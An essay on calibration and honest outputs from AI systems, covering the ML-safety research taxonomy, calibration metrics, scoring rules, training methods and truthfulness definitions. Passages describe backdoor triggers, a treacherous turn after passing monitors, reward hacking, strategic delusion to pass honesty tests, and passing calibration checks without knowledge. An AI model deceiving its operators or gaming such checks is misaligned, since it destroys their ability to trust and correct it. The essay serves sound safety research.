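# Calibration and honest outputs in AI safety: monitoring tools or properties of a system's goals

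## The four areas of machine learning safety and the place given to honest outputs

AI safety researchers want the outputs of machine learning systems to be calibrated and honest. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and honest when it asserts only what it holds to be true. Both properties matter because people act on these outputs in hospitals, on roads and in military command centres, often with no practical way of checking them first. It is less clear whether calibration and honesty should be treated as tools for monitoring a system or as properties of its goals.

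Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant uses an AI system to review changes to the plant's control software, and the system says of one change, "I am 90% sure this is safe." She could treat this statement like a reading on a pressure gauge. A gauge may be badly made, but nothing in it favours one reading over another, and she can check it against known pressures and correct for its errors. Or she could treat the statement like the word of a contractor who gets paid once she signs. His "90%" may be sincere, or it may be whatever figure gets the signature, and his good record on small jobs is weak evidence about a job where he has more to gain. Whether the statement's reliability is a feature of an instrument or of a speaker's aims affects which researchers should work on the problem and which tests should reassure the engineer.

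### Models, approval and operators

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, its weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs score well by some measure. A language model is a machine learning model that produces text. In the first stage of training, it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. This rewards truth only indirectly, because a widespread mistake is also a frequent continuation and a model can score well by repeating it.

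Developers of chatbots usually add a stage of training on human approval. People rate or compare the model's answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. This rewards answers for pleasing raters, so a wrong answer can score as well as a correct one when raters can't tell the difference. If raters happen to like a confident tone, training will tend to push the engineer's 90% upwards, even if no one intended it.

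The engineer in the example is an operator, someone who runs a system after its developers deploy it, watches its outputs, and can accept them, overrule them or shut the system down. Researchers also call these people "human monitors".

### Four areas of research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gave an early and influential answer to the question, though mostly through how it classified problems rather than through argument. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt were at UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI when they published the paper in September 2021. They wanted to list technical problems that machine learning researchers could start on within a few years, and they sorted these problems into four areas.

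Robustness research tries to build models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events. Monitoring research helps people inspect systems and identify hazards, which includes detecting malicious use, monitoring predictions and discovering unexpected model functions. Alignment research tries to build models that represent human values, many of them hard to specify, and pursue them safely. Systemic safety research, originally called external safety, applies machine learning to risks in how people handle the systems, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by the institutions in charge.

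The authors don't think any one area would be enough. A model with well-chosen objectives could still misgeneralise when something unprecedented happens, or be compromised by an attack on the software around it, so they treat the areas as layers of protection with different weaknesses. A footnote in their appendix compares monitoring to heeding a wet-floor sign, which reduces people's exposure to the hazard but leaves the floor just as wet. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. The footnote doesn't extend the example to alignment, but the natural counterpart would be a floor that doesn't get wet. In a later talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks described alignment as making a model "inherently less bad", so that it remains safe if some of the techniques for controlling it stop working.

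In this classification, the 2021 paper treats an honest output as a kind of sign that helps the people who read it, and groups it with other things that people read.

### Representative model outputs

Section 3.2 of the paper, "Representative Model Outputs", covers calibration and honesty. In the paper, an output is representative when it accurately reflects what the model knows and doesn't know. The section has one part on each topic, with separate reasons for studying it and a separate list of suggested research.

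The part on calibration starts from every operator's need to decide when to trust a deployed system and when to override it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about operators who can't tell, because they may defer to the system too readily and gradually hand over more control than they meant to. Operators need a sense of the model's domain of competence, the set of inputs it can handle, and a model can convey the limits of that domain by expressing uncertainty near them. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues considered the uncertainties that models expressed unreliable and often overconfident.

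The paper suggests that researchers could keep improving calibration on ordinary test data, but it describes test data unlike anything in training as the greater challenge. That is also where an operator most needs a warning. Future systems could state their uncertainty in words and break it into contingencies, such as a 60% chance of event A if event B occurs and a 25% chance if it doesn't. An operator who thinks B is as likely as not can combine these figures to get 42.5% for A, then move to 60% if she learns that B has happened. She couldn't make that update from the 42.5% figure alone. The paper also proposes that models attach calibrated confidences to whole sentences and paragraphs of free-form text. This is much less straightforward than assigning a probability to a single label, because a paragraph can be partly right and partly wrong.

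The part on honest and truthful outputs begins with criticisms of the language models of the time. When asked to explain an answer, they made up fluent, grammatical explanations, and they gave different ones when asked again. Larger models repeated more misconceptions than smaller ones, and models sometimes gave worse answers than they were able to give. This last problem is rather different from the others because it is a gap between what the model can do and what it outputs, which more knowledge wouldn't close.

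The paper's reason for this work again concerns the operator. If models assert only what they believe, the paper argues, their outputs will give human monitors "a more accurate impression of their beliefs". "Belief" is shorthand for whatever a system represents as true, and one can accept the argument without deciding whether a model believes things in the way a person does. The argument doesn't address *why* a model might output something other than what it represents as true. It applies equally to a miscalibrated gauge and a self-interested contractor, since both would give an inaccurate impression.

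The proposed research is of two rather different kinds. Some of it gives people ways to detect a model's false or insincere statements. Researchers could build evaluations that look for inconsistency, on the grounds that a model that contradicts itself can't have been asserting only what it believes. They could also build tools that detect when a model is hallucinating, that is, presenting invented information as fact. The inference from inconsistency assumes that the model has one settled belief on the matter, but people quite often hold conflicting beliefs and state them sincerely. Nor does consistency show that a model is honest, since a model that repeats the same falsehood every time will pass. Still, the test is useful because nobody needs to know the right answer to run it.

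Other proposals would change the model. The authors suggest training environments and objectives that discourage models from stating falsehoods, repeating misconceptions or spreading disinformation. They also ask researchers to work out what it would mean for a model to assert its true beliefs, or to give the right impression, so that models stop giving worse answers when they have better ones. Given the four definitions, a reader might have expected to find these proposals under alignment, since they are about what training rewards.

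### The neighbouring problems

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't limit monitoring to observation, as the rest of the monitoring section shows. This weakens the objection that honesty was in the wrong place from the start.

That section begins with anomaly detection. An anomaly detector flags inputs or events unlike those a system has encountered before, so that a person can review them or the system can fall back on a cautious default. The paper models this approach on the organisations that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, and notes that operators stop responding to a detector that raises too many false alarms. Detectors can also catch misuse, because malicious users have a reason to try new methods.

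A backdoored model behaves normally except when it meets a trigger that an attacker has planted, usually by tampering with the training data. The paper's example is a facial recognition system that controls entry to a building and lets in anyone wearing a particular item of jewellery. Ordinary testing will hardly ever find such a backdoor, because the testers would have to try that jewellery by chance.

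The section ends with hazardous capabilities that emerge without being planned. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, though they hadn't set out to teach it any. The paper proposes that large research groups scan models for such capabilities, and perhaps one day predict them from a model's weights alone. It also proposes training techniques that keep a model from acquiring a hazardous capability or make it forget one it already has. These techniques change the model, but the paper still lists them under monitoring. The boundary of monitoring was therefore loose in general, and we can't infer much about honesty in particular from the training proposals in section 3.2. Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a short companion post, described the aim of monitoring research as creating "tools and features"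 that help operators, and "features" could include things that developers build into the model itself.

The alignment section of the paper describes four difficulties with objectives. First, they are hard to specify, because systems will optimise what someone can measure, and clicks and watch time are easy to measure while wellbeing is not. Second, they are hard to optimise even once specified, partly because a system that breaks a large goal into smaller ones may serve the smaller ones at the expense of the whole. Third, they are brittle under optimisation pressure. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, since the score was only a proxy for winning the race. Fourth, pursuing them has side effects that neither the designer nor the system intended, which is why the paper favours agents that act cautiously and prefer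 reversible steps.

Human approval is one of these stand-ins, and when the authors discuss how a system might game it, they refer to section 3.2 for part of the remedy. The alignment section also mentions honesty directly once, in a list of research directions, where the authors say that work on controlling generated text could help chatbots exhibit virtues "such as friendliness and honesty". This is a passing remark, and I wouldn't build much on it, but it shows that in 2021 the same four authors described honesty as a character trait in one section and as an aid to the operator in another, apparently without seeing a conflict.

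### The authors' reasons and their audience

Hendrycks explained some of the thinking behind the paper in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research. Many people in the field were calling for more "interpretability", the study of what goes on inside models. Hendrycks wrote that he and his co-authors had avoided such a broad call and had picked specific problems related to transparency, which they thought were more tractable and more neglected. His two examples were making models honest and detecting emergent functions. They thought of honesty as a way of seeing into a system, and this is about as close as they came to explaining its place in the paper.

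In his comments in the Alignment Newsletter, he also gave a reason that section 3.2 leaves out, which is that making models honest "is a way to avoid many treacherous turns". This was his only line on representative outputs as he connected each of the paper's problems to existential risk, the risk of an event that would permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. A treacherous turn happens when a system that behaved well while people could correct it acts against them once they no longer can. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) places the danger after the system has passed its monitors' checks or become able to overpower them. An honest system would presumably reveal such a plan if an operator asked about it in time.

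The example of an operator wondering whether to override a forecast is deliberately far from existential risk. Hendrycks explained that he and his colleagues wrote the paper for machine learning researchers, over a third of whom he hoped would eventually work on safety. To avoid putting them off, the paper left out the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and kept existential risk implicit, or hinted at it with the phrase "permanent catastrophe". The phrase appears in the appendix, where Hendrycks and colleagues rate their twelve problems. Representative outputs are among the five with the top mark for importance, which is reserved for work that directly reduces risks from "more plausible permanent catastrophes". The problem received middling marks for neglectedness and tractability.

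The intended audience may also have affected the choice of category, though none of the authors said so. A researcher who has never thought about machines with their own plans can still see why it is useful for a model to report its uncertainty accurately. Hendrycks later covered many of the same problems in a 2022 post that explicitly discussed existential risk. In it he called the idea of "faithful outputs" a very easy sell to the machine learning community, and he listed honesty under alignment.

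## Calibration as a match between confidence and record

When Hendrycks listed honesty under alignment in 2022, he left calibration under monitoring. Calibration looks like a monitoring tool because an evaluator can measure it without examining a system's internals or guessing at its aims. The evaluator needs a record of the system's answers, the confidence attached to each, and a way to check which answers were right. Hendrycks and colleagues explained the idea with a weather forecast. If a model is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70% of the occasions when the model gives a 70% chance of rain.

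More formally, let q be the confidence that a system attaches to an answer. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value r that q can take,

P(the answer is correct | q = r) = r.

This condition applies only to groups of answers. If the chemical engineer's system is 90% sure that a software change is safe and the change causes a leak, the 90% may still have been right, since a calibrated system is wrong on about one in ten of the changes it is 90% sure about. She can judge the figure only by checking whether many changes that received it were safe.

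An evaluator can get a language model's confidence in two ways. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and an evaluator with access to these numbers can calculate how probable the answer was. The model can also state its confidence in writing, as in "I am 90% sure". It generates this figure the same way it generates other text, and the figure may not match the token probabilities.

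### Two measures of calibration error

Since a real record is finite, evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Suppose bin i holds nᵢ of the N answers, with average confidence cᵢ and accuracy aᵢ. Expected calibration error is the average gap between them, weighted by the size of the bin:

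ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ (nᵢ/N) × (aᵢ − cᵢ)² )

Suppose a system gives 500 answers with 90% confidence and gets 400 right, then gives another 500 with 60% confidence and gets 300 right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first bin, a gap of 0.10, and 60% in the second, a gap of zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and the root-mean-square error is √(0.5 × 0.10²), or about 0.07.

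Squaring gives large gaps more weight. A system that was off by 0.05 on all its answers would have the same expected calibration error of 0.05, but its root-mean-square error would also be 0.05. An operator worried about one badly misleading group of answers will prefer the squared measure or the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin.

Both measures depend on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose one bin contains equal numbers of answers given at 82% and 88% confidence, and the system gets 90% of the first group right but only 80% of the second. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so it shows no error. Narrower bins would reveal the problem, but they contain fewer answers, and a system that is well calibrated at 90% could easily get only eight out of ten right by chance.

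### Calibrated and uninformative

Another system could give the same 1,000 answers and attach 70% to every one. Since 700 of them are right, its calibration error is zero on either measure. Yet the operator can't tell from its confidence levels which answers to trust. If she has time to check 500 answers, she might as well pick them at random, which will find about 150 of the 300 mistakes. With the miscalibrated system, she could check the answers marked 60% and find 200 mistakes.

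Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as two separate jobs. A forecaster sorts cases into bins and then puts a label, the stated probability, on each bin. Calibration concerns only the labels. To assess both jobs, they recommend the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The score splits exactly into two parts:

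Brier score = calibration part + refinement part

The calibration part is the square of the root-mean-square error if each bin contains a single stated probability. The refinement part is the average variance within the bins, where a bin with accuracy a has variance a(1 − a). It is small when the answers in each bin are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and relabelling the bins with different probabilities doesn't change it.

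| System | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half the answers, 60% on the rest | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 80% on half the answers, 60% on the rest | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The miscalibrated system has a slightly better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one, and relabelling its 90% answers as 80% improves the score further. Foster and Hart give a starker example, in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days has a Brier score of zero, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25, though both are perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days is miscalibrated but still separates the two kinds of day perfectly.

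Miscalibrated confidence levels are easier to fix than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. An operator who knows that answers given with 90% confidence have been right 80% of the time so far can make the correction herself. One method is to replace each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave it. Foster and Hart prove that, over the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the calibration part, even if conditions keep changing. The operator must keep learning which answers were right for this to work.

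There are still good reasons to want the labels right from the beginning. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who hears the chance of rain in an unfamiliar city. Locals may have learned from experience which figures call for an umbrella, but she can only use the forecast if 70% means 70%. The paper also describes a large online retailer whose old model forecast too low. Staff placing orders had learned to buy more than it suggested. When the company switched to a calibrated and much more accurate model, they kept adding their usual margin, and the retailer lost money until they adjusted. The same could happen to an operator who has learned to discount her system's confidence and then receives an update that makes it better calibrated.

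### Scores that reward the real probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks an answer has probability p of being right and reports r. Under the Brier score, the loss is (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when r = p. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does best by reporting its real probability, which makes the Brier score a *proper* scoring rule. With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21, and a report of 0.9 raises it to 0.25. The argument doesn't show that honest reporting is best for a forecaster who also cares how people respond.

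Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. If the loss were the distance between report and outcome, the expected loss would be p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. For p = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1, so the forecaster should claim certainty. The logarithmic score is proper. Its loss is −log r for a right answer and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one, which makes the loss infinite for a wrong answer given with complete confidence.

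An operator's decisions also create a scoring rule. If installing a faulty change would be nine times as bad as holding back a good one, an engineer should install a change only when the probability that it is good is above 90%, and errors in the system's figures harm her whenever they put her on the wrong side of that line. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the calibration part of this score is exactly her regret, meaning how much worse she does by taking the figures at face value than by acting on how often answers at each figure turned out to be right. They also show that if a forecaster's calibration error goes to zero under the Brier score, it goes to zero under every bounded proper scoring rule, so a cautious engineer and a bold one can rely on the same calibrated source.

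The value of a forecaster's refinement depends on the decision it is used for. Of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one may be more useful for some decisions and the other for different ones, so the Brier score alone can't determine which system an operator should buy.

### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models ask for an answer and mark it right or wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this marking for much of the overconfidence in current systems. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Guessing therefore beats abstaining whenever p is above zero, and a model that always guesses will outscore one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure.

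Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a graded rubric that can give partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score below an answer rated fair that contains invented facts. Developers who optimise for these benchmarks train their models to bluff. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

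Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the instructions. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. With a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2.

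Some school examinations, once including the American SAT, have used similar penalties for wrong answers. Telling the model the threshold for each question is new, as is building it into the main benchmarks, where developers compete, rather than into another specialised test. Without a stated threshold, developers would have to guess how cautious the examiner wanted a model to be, and no single model would be best for every examiner.

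Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it responds correctly to every threshold. The model never has to state a probability, and an evaluator can test its calibration by varying t and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. However, the penalty only shows whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold, whereas the Brier score rewards the model for reporting its confidence as a number.

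### Effects of training on calibration

Language models are first trained to predict text, using a form of the logarithmic score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this tends to calibrate the model's probabilities in at least a minimal sense. If the model gave too much probability overall to the statements it ranked as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement.

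This sort of calibration doesn't prevent false statements and may guarantee some. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned it can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model calibrated in their sense must make errors on facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A model could avoid these errors by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but its output would no longer match the distribution of its training text.

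Later training can weaken the calibration. In an early example, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave token probabilities on multiple-choice questions that closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that earn higher rewards. To train models to reason at length before answering, developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same scoring that encourages guessing on tests.

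Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, give an answer, analyse its own uncertainty and write down a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on q. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

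p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by choosing the answer with the largest p and setting q = p. Both halves of the reward are necessary. With the Brier loss alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and assigning it 0% confidence. The logarithmic score could not replace the Brier loss because it punishes uncertainty too heavily. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19 on average, which is worse than the zero for a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

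The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. Ordinary right-or-wrong training gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error of 0.37. RLCR gave almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, but a calibration error of 0.03.

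The error of 0.37 is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time and being right 63% of the time. The AUROC after ordinary training also fits this reading. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it depends only on how the confidence levels rank the answers. It was 0.50 after ordinary training, no better than chance, and 0.69 after RLCR.

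On six sets of questions unlike those in training, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the model before either kind of training. This is a large improvement, but a confidence figure that is off by 21 points on average is still a poor guide, and Hendrycks and colleagues had called these conditions the greater challenge. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

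Most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers only prompted the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty, the error on the training task fell from 0.37 to 0.34. With the new reward but without the written analysis, the error was 0.09.

Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on the unfamiliar ones, not much worse than RLCR's. RLCR was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions (an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58), but in a second experiment, on mathematics, the separate model did this better on the kind of problems used in training (0.78 against 0.67). On this evidence, an operator can get calibrated confidence either by changing the system or by adding a monitor, which requires running a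 second large model.

### How well calibrated recent models are

The best models of 2025 and 2026 are reasonably well calibrated on some tests, though models differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports accuracy, expected calibration error and Brier score for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The last column below, calculated from the accuracy, is roughly the Brier score each model would have received if it had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence.

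| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
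| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three models' confidence is off by seven to nine points on average, but it still helps separate right answers from wrong ones, since their Brier scores are well below the constant-confidence figures. The confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 is no more useful to an operator than a constant, and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, is considerably less useful. Claude Opus 4.6 is only slightly more accurate than Opus 4.5 but has about half the calibration error, so calibration can improve without much change in ability. A human tester had the lowest calibration error in the benchmark.

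Results on mathematical proofs are weaker. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that none of the models it tested were well calibrated. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.12, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.13. The three models differed much more in the error on their highest-confidence answers, which matters to an operator who accepts only those answers. That error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Despite its relatively good calibration, Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time on these tasks.

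Questions that nobody has answered are even less familiar. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the remaining 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so they carried some information about which conjectures it would settle. This doesn't show that the probabilities were calibrated, because halving every one of them would leave the AUROC unchanged.

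Token probabilities may be a poor measure of confidence in models that reason before they answer. When Damani and colleagues used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence of their ordinarily trained model, the calibration error was 0.36 on the training task and 0.42 on unfamiliar ones, nearly as bad as with the model's written confidence figures. They explain that the model typically settles on an answer during its reasoning, so when it writes the answer out, the tokens have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

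### Passing the test without knowing anything

The system that always gave 70% had to know its overall accuracy, but a forecaster can pass a calibration test with less knowledge. Foster and Vohra (1998) prove in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster that knows nothing about the weather can make its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as it likes over the long run, whatever sequence of weather occurs.

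The forecaster has to randomise, because otherwise Nature can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 points. Randomising prevents this because Nature no longer knows which figure the forecaster will announce.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that starts with an easier game, in which Nature must reveal its strategy first, including any odds it uses. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest point on a fine grid and announce it, and would almost certainly be well calibrated over a long enough run. So the forecaster has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy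 that does well against all of them, and can use it without knowing which one Nature has chosen.

The 2021 paper by Foster and Hart shows how such a strategy can work. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days with a 60% forecast and on fewer than 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The forecaster picks between 60% and 70% at random. Rain would improve the record at 70% and worsen it at 60%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right odds, these effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains, and a finer grid of possible forecasts leaves a smaller remainder. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster is repairing its past record and makes no real prediction about tomorrow.

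An ignorant forecaster can pass more demanding tests too. Even if an evaluator checks calibration separately on even days, on days after rain, or on any countable list of such subsequences, a suitable randomised strategy will pass. Foster and Vohra also report a more general result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a finite number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass it, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same high probability.

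A monitor therefore can't treat a good calibration record alone as evidence of knowledge. A good Brier score is harder to get without knowledge. If it rains independently each day with probability one half, no strategy can reliably get a long-run score below 0.25. When the weather has a pattern, a forecaster must recognise it to better separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't. So an evaluator should compare a system's Brier score with that of a constant forecast, or of a rival system on the same questions. The theorem also shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without being honest, since the randomising forecaster announces figures it has no reason to believe.

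Calibrated language models aren't necessarily playing this trick, because it requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A model with fixed weights that answers separate users, none of whom report back, can't track its record and adjust later forecasts to correct it. Calibration also still has some value to the operator despite this result. If it rains on 70% of the days to which the ignorant forecaster gives a 70% chance, a traveller who acts on that figure isn't misled on average, although a better forecaster would have spared her from carrying an umbrella on some dry days.

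A calibrated record describes past answers as a group, so a few of them can still be badly wrong or even deliberately false. The record gives the engineer at the chemical plant reason to trust the system's 90% figure for the change she is considering only if that change resembles the earlier ones and the system handles it the same way.

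## Truthfulness, honesty and faithful explanation

A single answer can mislead the engineer in several ways that a calibration record doesn't distinguish. Hendrycks and colleagues want models to represent their understanding "accurately, honestly, and faithfully". They list these three requirements together without defining them, but a system can meet one while failing another.

"Accurately" is the least clear of the three. A model that accurately reports a mistaken understanding would satisfy a literal reading of the sentence. But the same part of the paper also includes a demand, usually called truthfulness, that models not state falsehoods. Whether a model meets this demand depends on the world, not on the model's understanding of it.

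### Four answers to one question

The clearest definitions of truthfulness and honesty come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for standards that AI speech should meet. They define both properties as conditions on every statement S that a system makes:

Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

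A third property is being *undeluded*, which means that everything the system believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. A system that never states anything also counts as truthful and honest, so the definitions are only useful if the system is also required to give informative answers.

Suppose the engineer at the chemical plant asks whether a software change disables the high-pressure alarm, and it does. The system can give her four kinds of answer.

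| Answer | What the system holds to be true | Truthful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | The change disables the alarm | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes" | The alarm still works | Yes | No |
| "No" | The alarm still works | No | Yes |
| "No" | The change disables the alarm | No | No |

The engineer sees only a "yes" or a "no". She can inspect the software to find out whether the answer is true, but not whether the system believed it.

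Training could lead a system to give a true answer that it disbelieves. If raters rewarded warnings, a system might answer "yes" whenever it was asked whether an alarm had been disabled, whatever its own analysis showed, and here the warning happens to be right. Some definitions of deception cover this case. The definition in *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) requires that the recipient's belief differ from the system's own and that the system stand to gain from what the recipient does, but it does not require the recipient's belief to be false.

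Better information about the control software should correct the sincere false answer but would not correct the insincere one, because in that case the system already has the right answer.

Models produce some insincere falsehoods when nothing in the situation rewards lying, so not every insincere falsehood should be called a lie. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models trivia questions and picked out those that a model consistently answered correctly. They then put the same questions in differently worded but harmless prompts, and the models got some of them wrong. In 9% to 43% of cases the models gave the wrong answer with high certainty. To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers adjusted their internal activity to favour correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions that the models had seemed to know and less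 than 8% of the errors on the others. Simhi and colleagues call these errors "dishonest" hallucinations, in quotation marks. The label fits the definition in *Truthful AI*, but nothing suggests that the models were trying to make anyone believe something false.

### Why *Truthful AI* prefers truthfulness

Evans and colleagues want regulators and developers to adopt truthfulness standards first, for several reasons, rather than rely on honesty alone. An evaluator can check truthfulness against the facts, but checking honesty requires finding out what a system believes. A developer could evade an honesty standard by building a system so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Responsibility can also get lost between systems. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, the company has arguably lied even though she hasn't, and a network of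 AI systems could divide its knowledge in a similar way.

Their most interesting objection is that a system can satisfy a demand for honesty by changing its beliefs instead of its statements. If training rewards a system both for being honest and for making some false statement, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. They call this "strategic delusion". A system that came to believe in this way that every profitable software change was safe would pass any honesty test.

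Truthfulness is hard to require of a system because the system may be wrong through no fault of its own, and the people judging it may not know the truth either. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard applies regardless of why the system made the statement.

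### Cases the definitions handle badly

A sincerely overconfident system is honest but badly calibrated. If it gives 90% as its confidence because its own estimate is 90%, it has reported its state correctly, even if such answers are right only 60% of the time. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) uses a different definition, taken from a saying of Confucius, in which an honest model answers the questions it knows and admits when it doesn't know. The paper estimates what a model knows from how often it gets a question right over repeated attempts. Under this definition, a model that sincerely repeats a misconception fails to be honest, because it doesn't "know" the answer and should have said so.

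Their honesty score averages the rate at which the model declines questions it can't answer correctly and the rate at which it avoids declining questions it could answer before the honesty training. The second rate prevents a model from earning full marks by refusing everything. The score is a useful measure of whether a model knows its limits, but it can't distinguish ignorance from insincerity, which is harder for an operator to notice.

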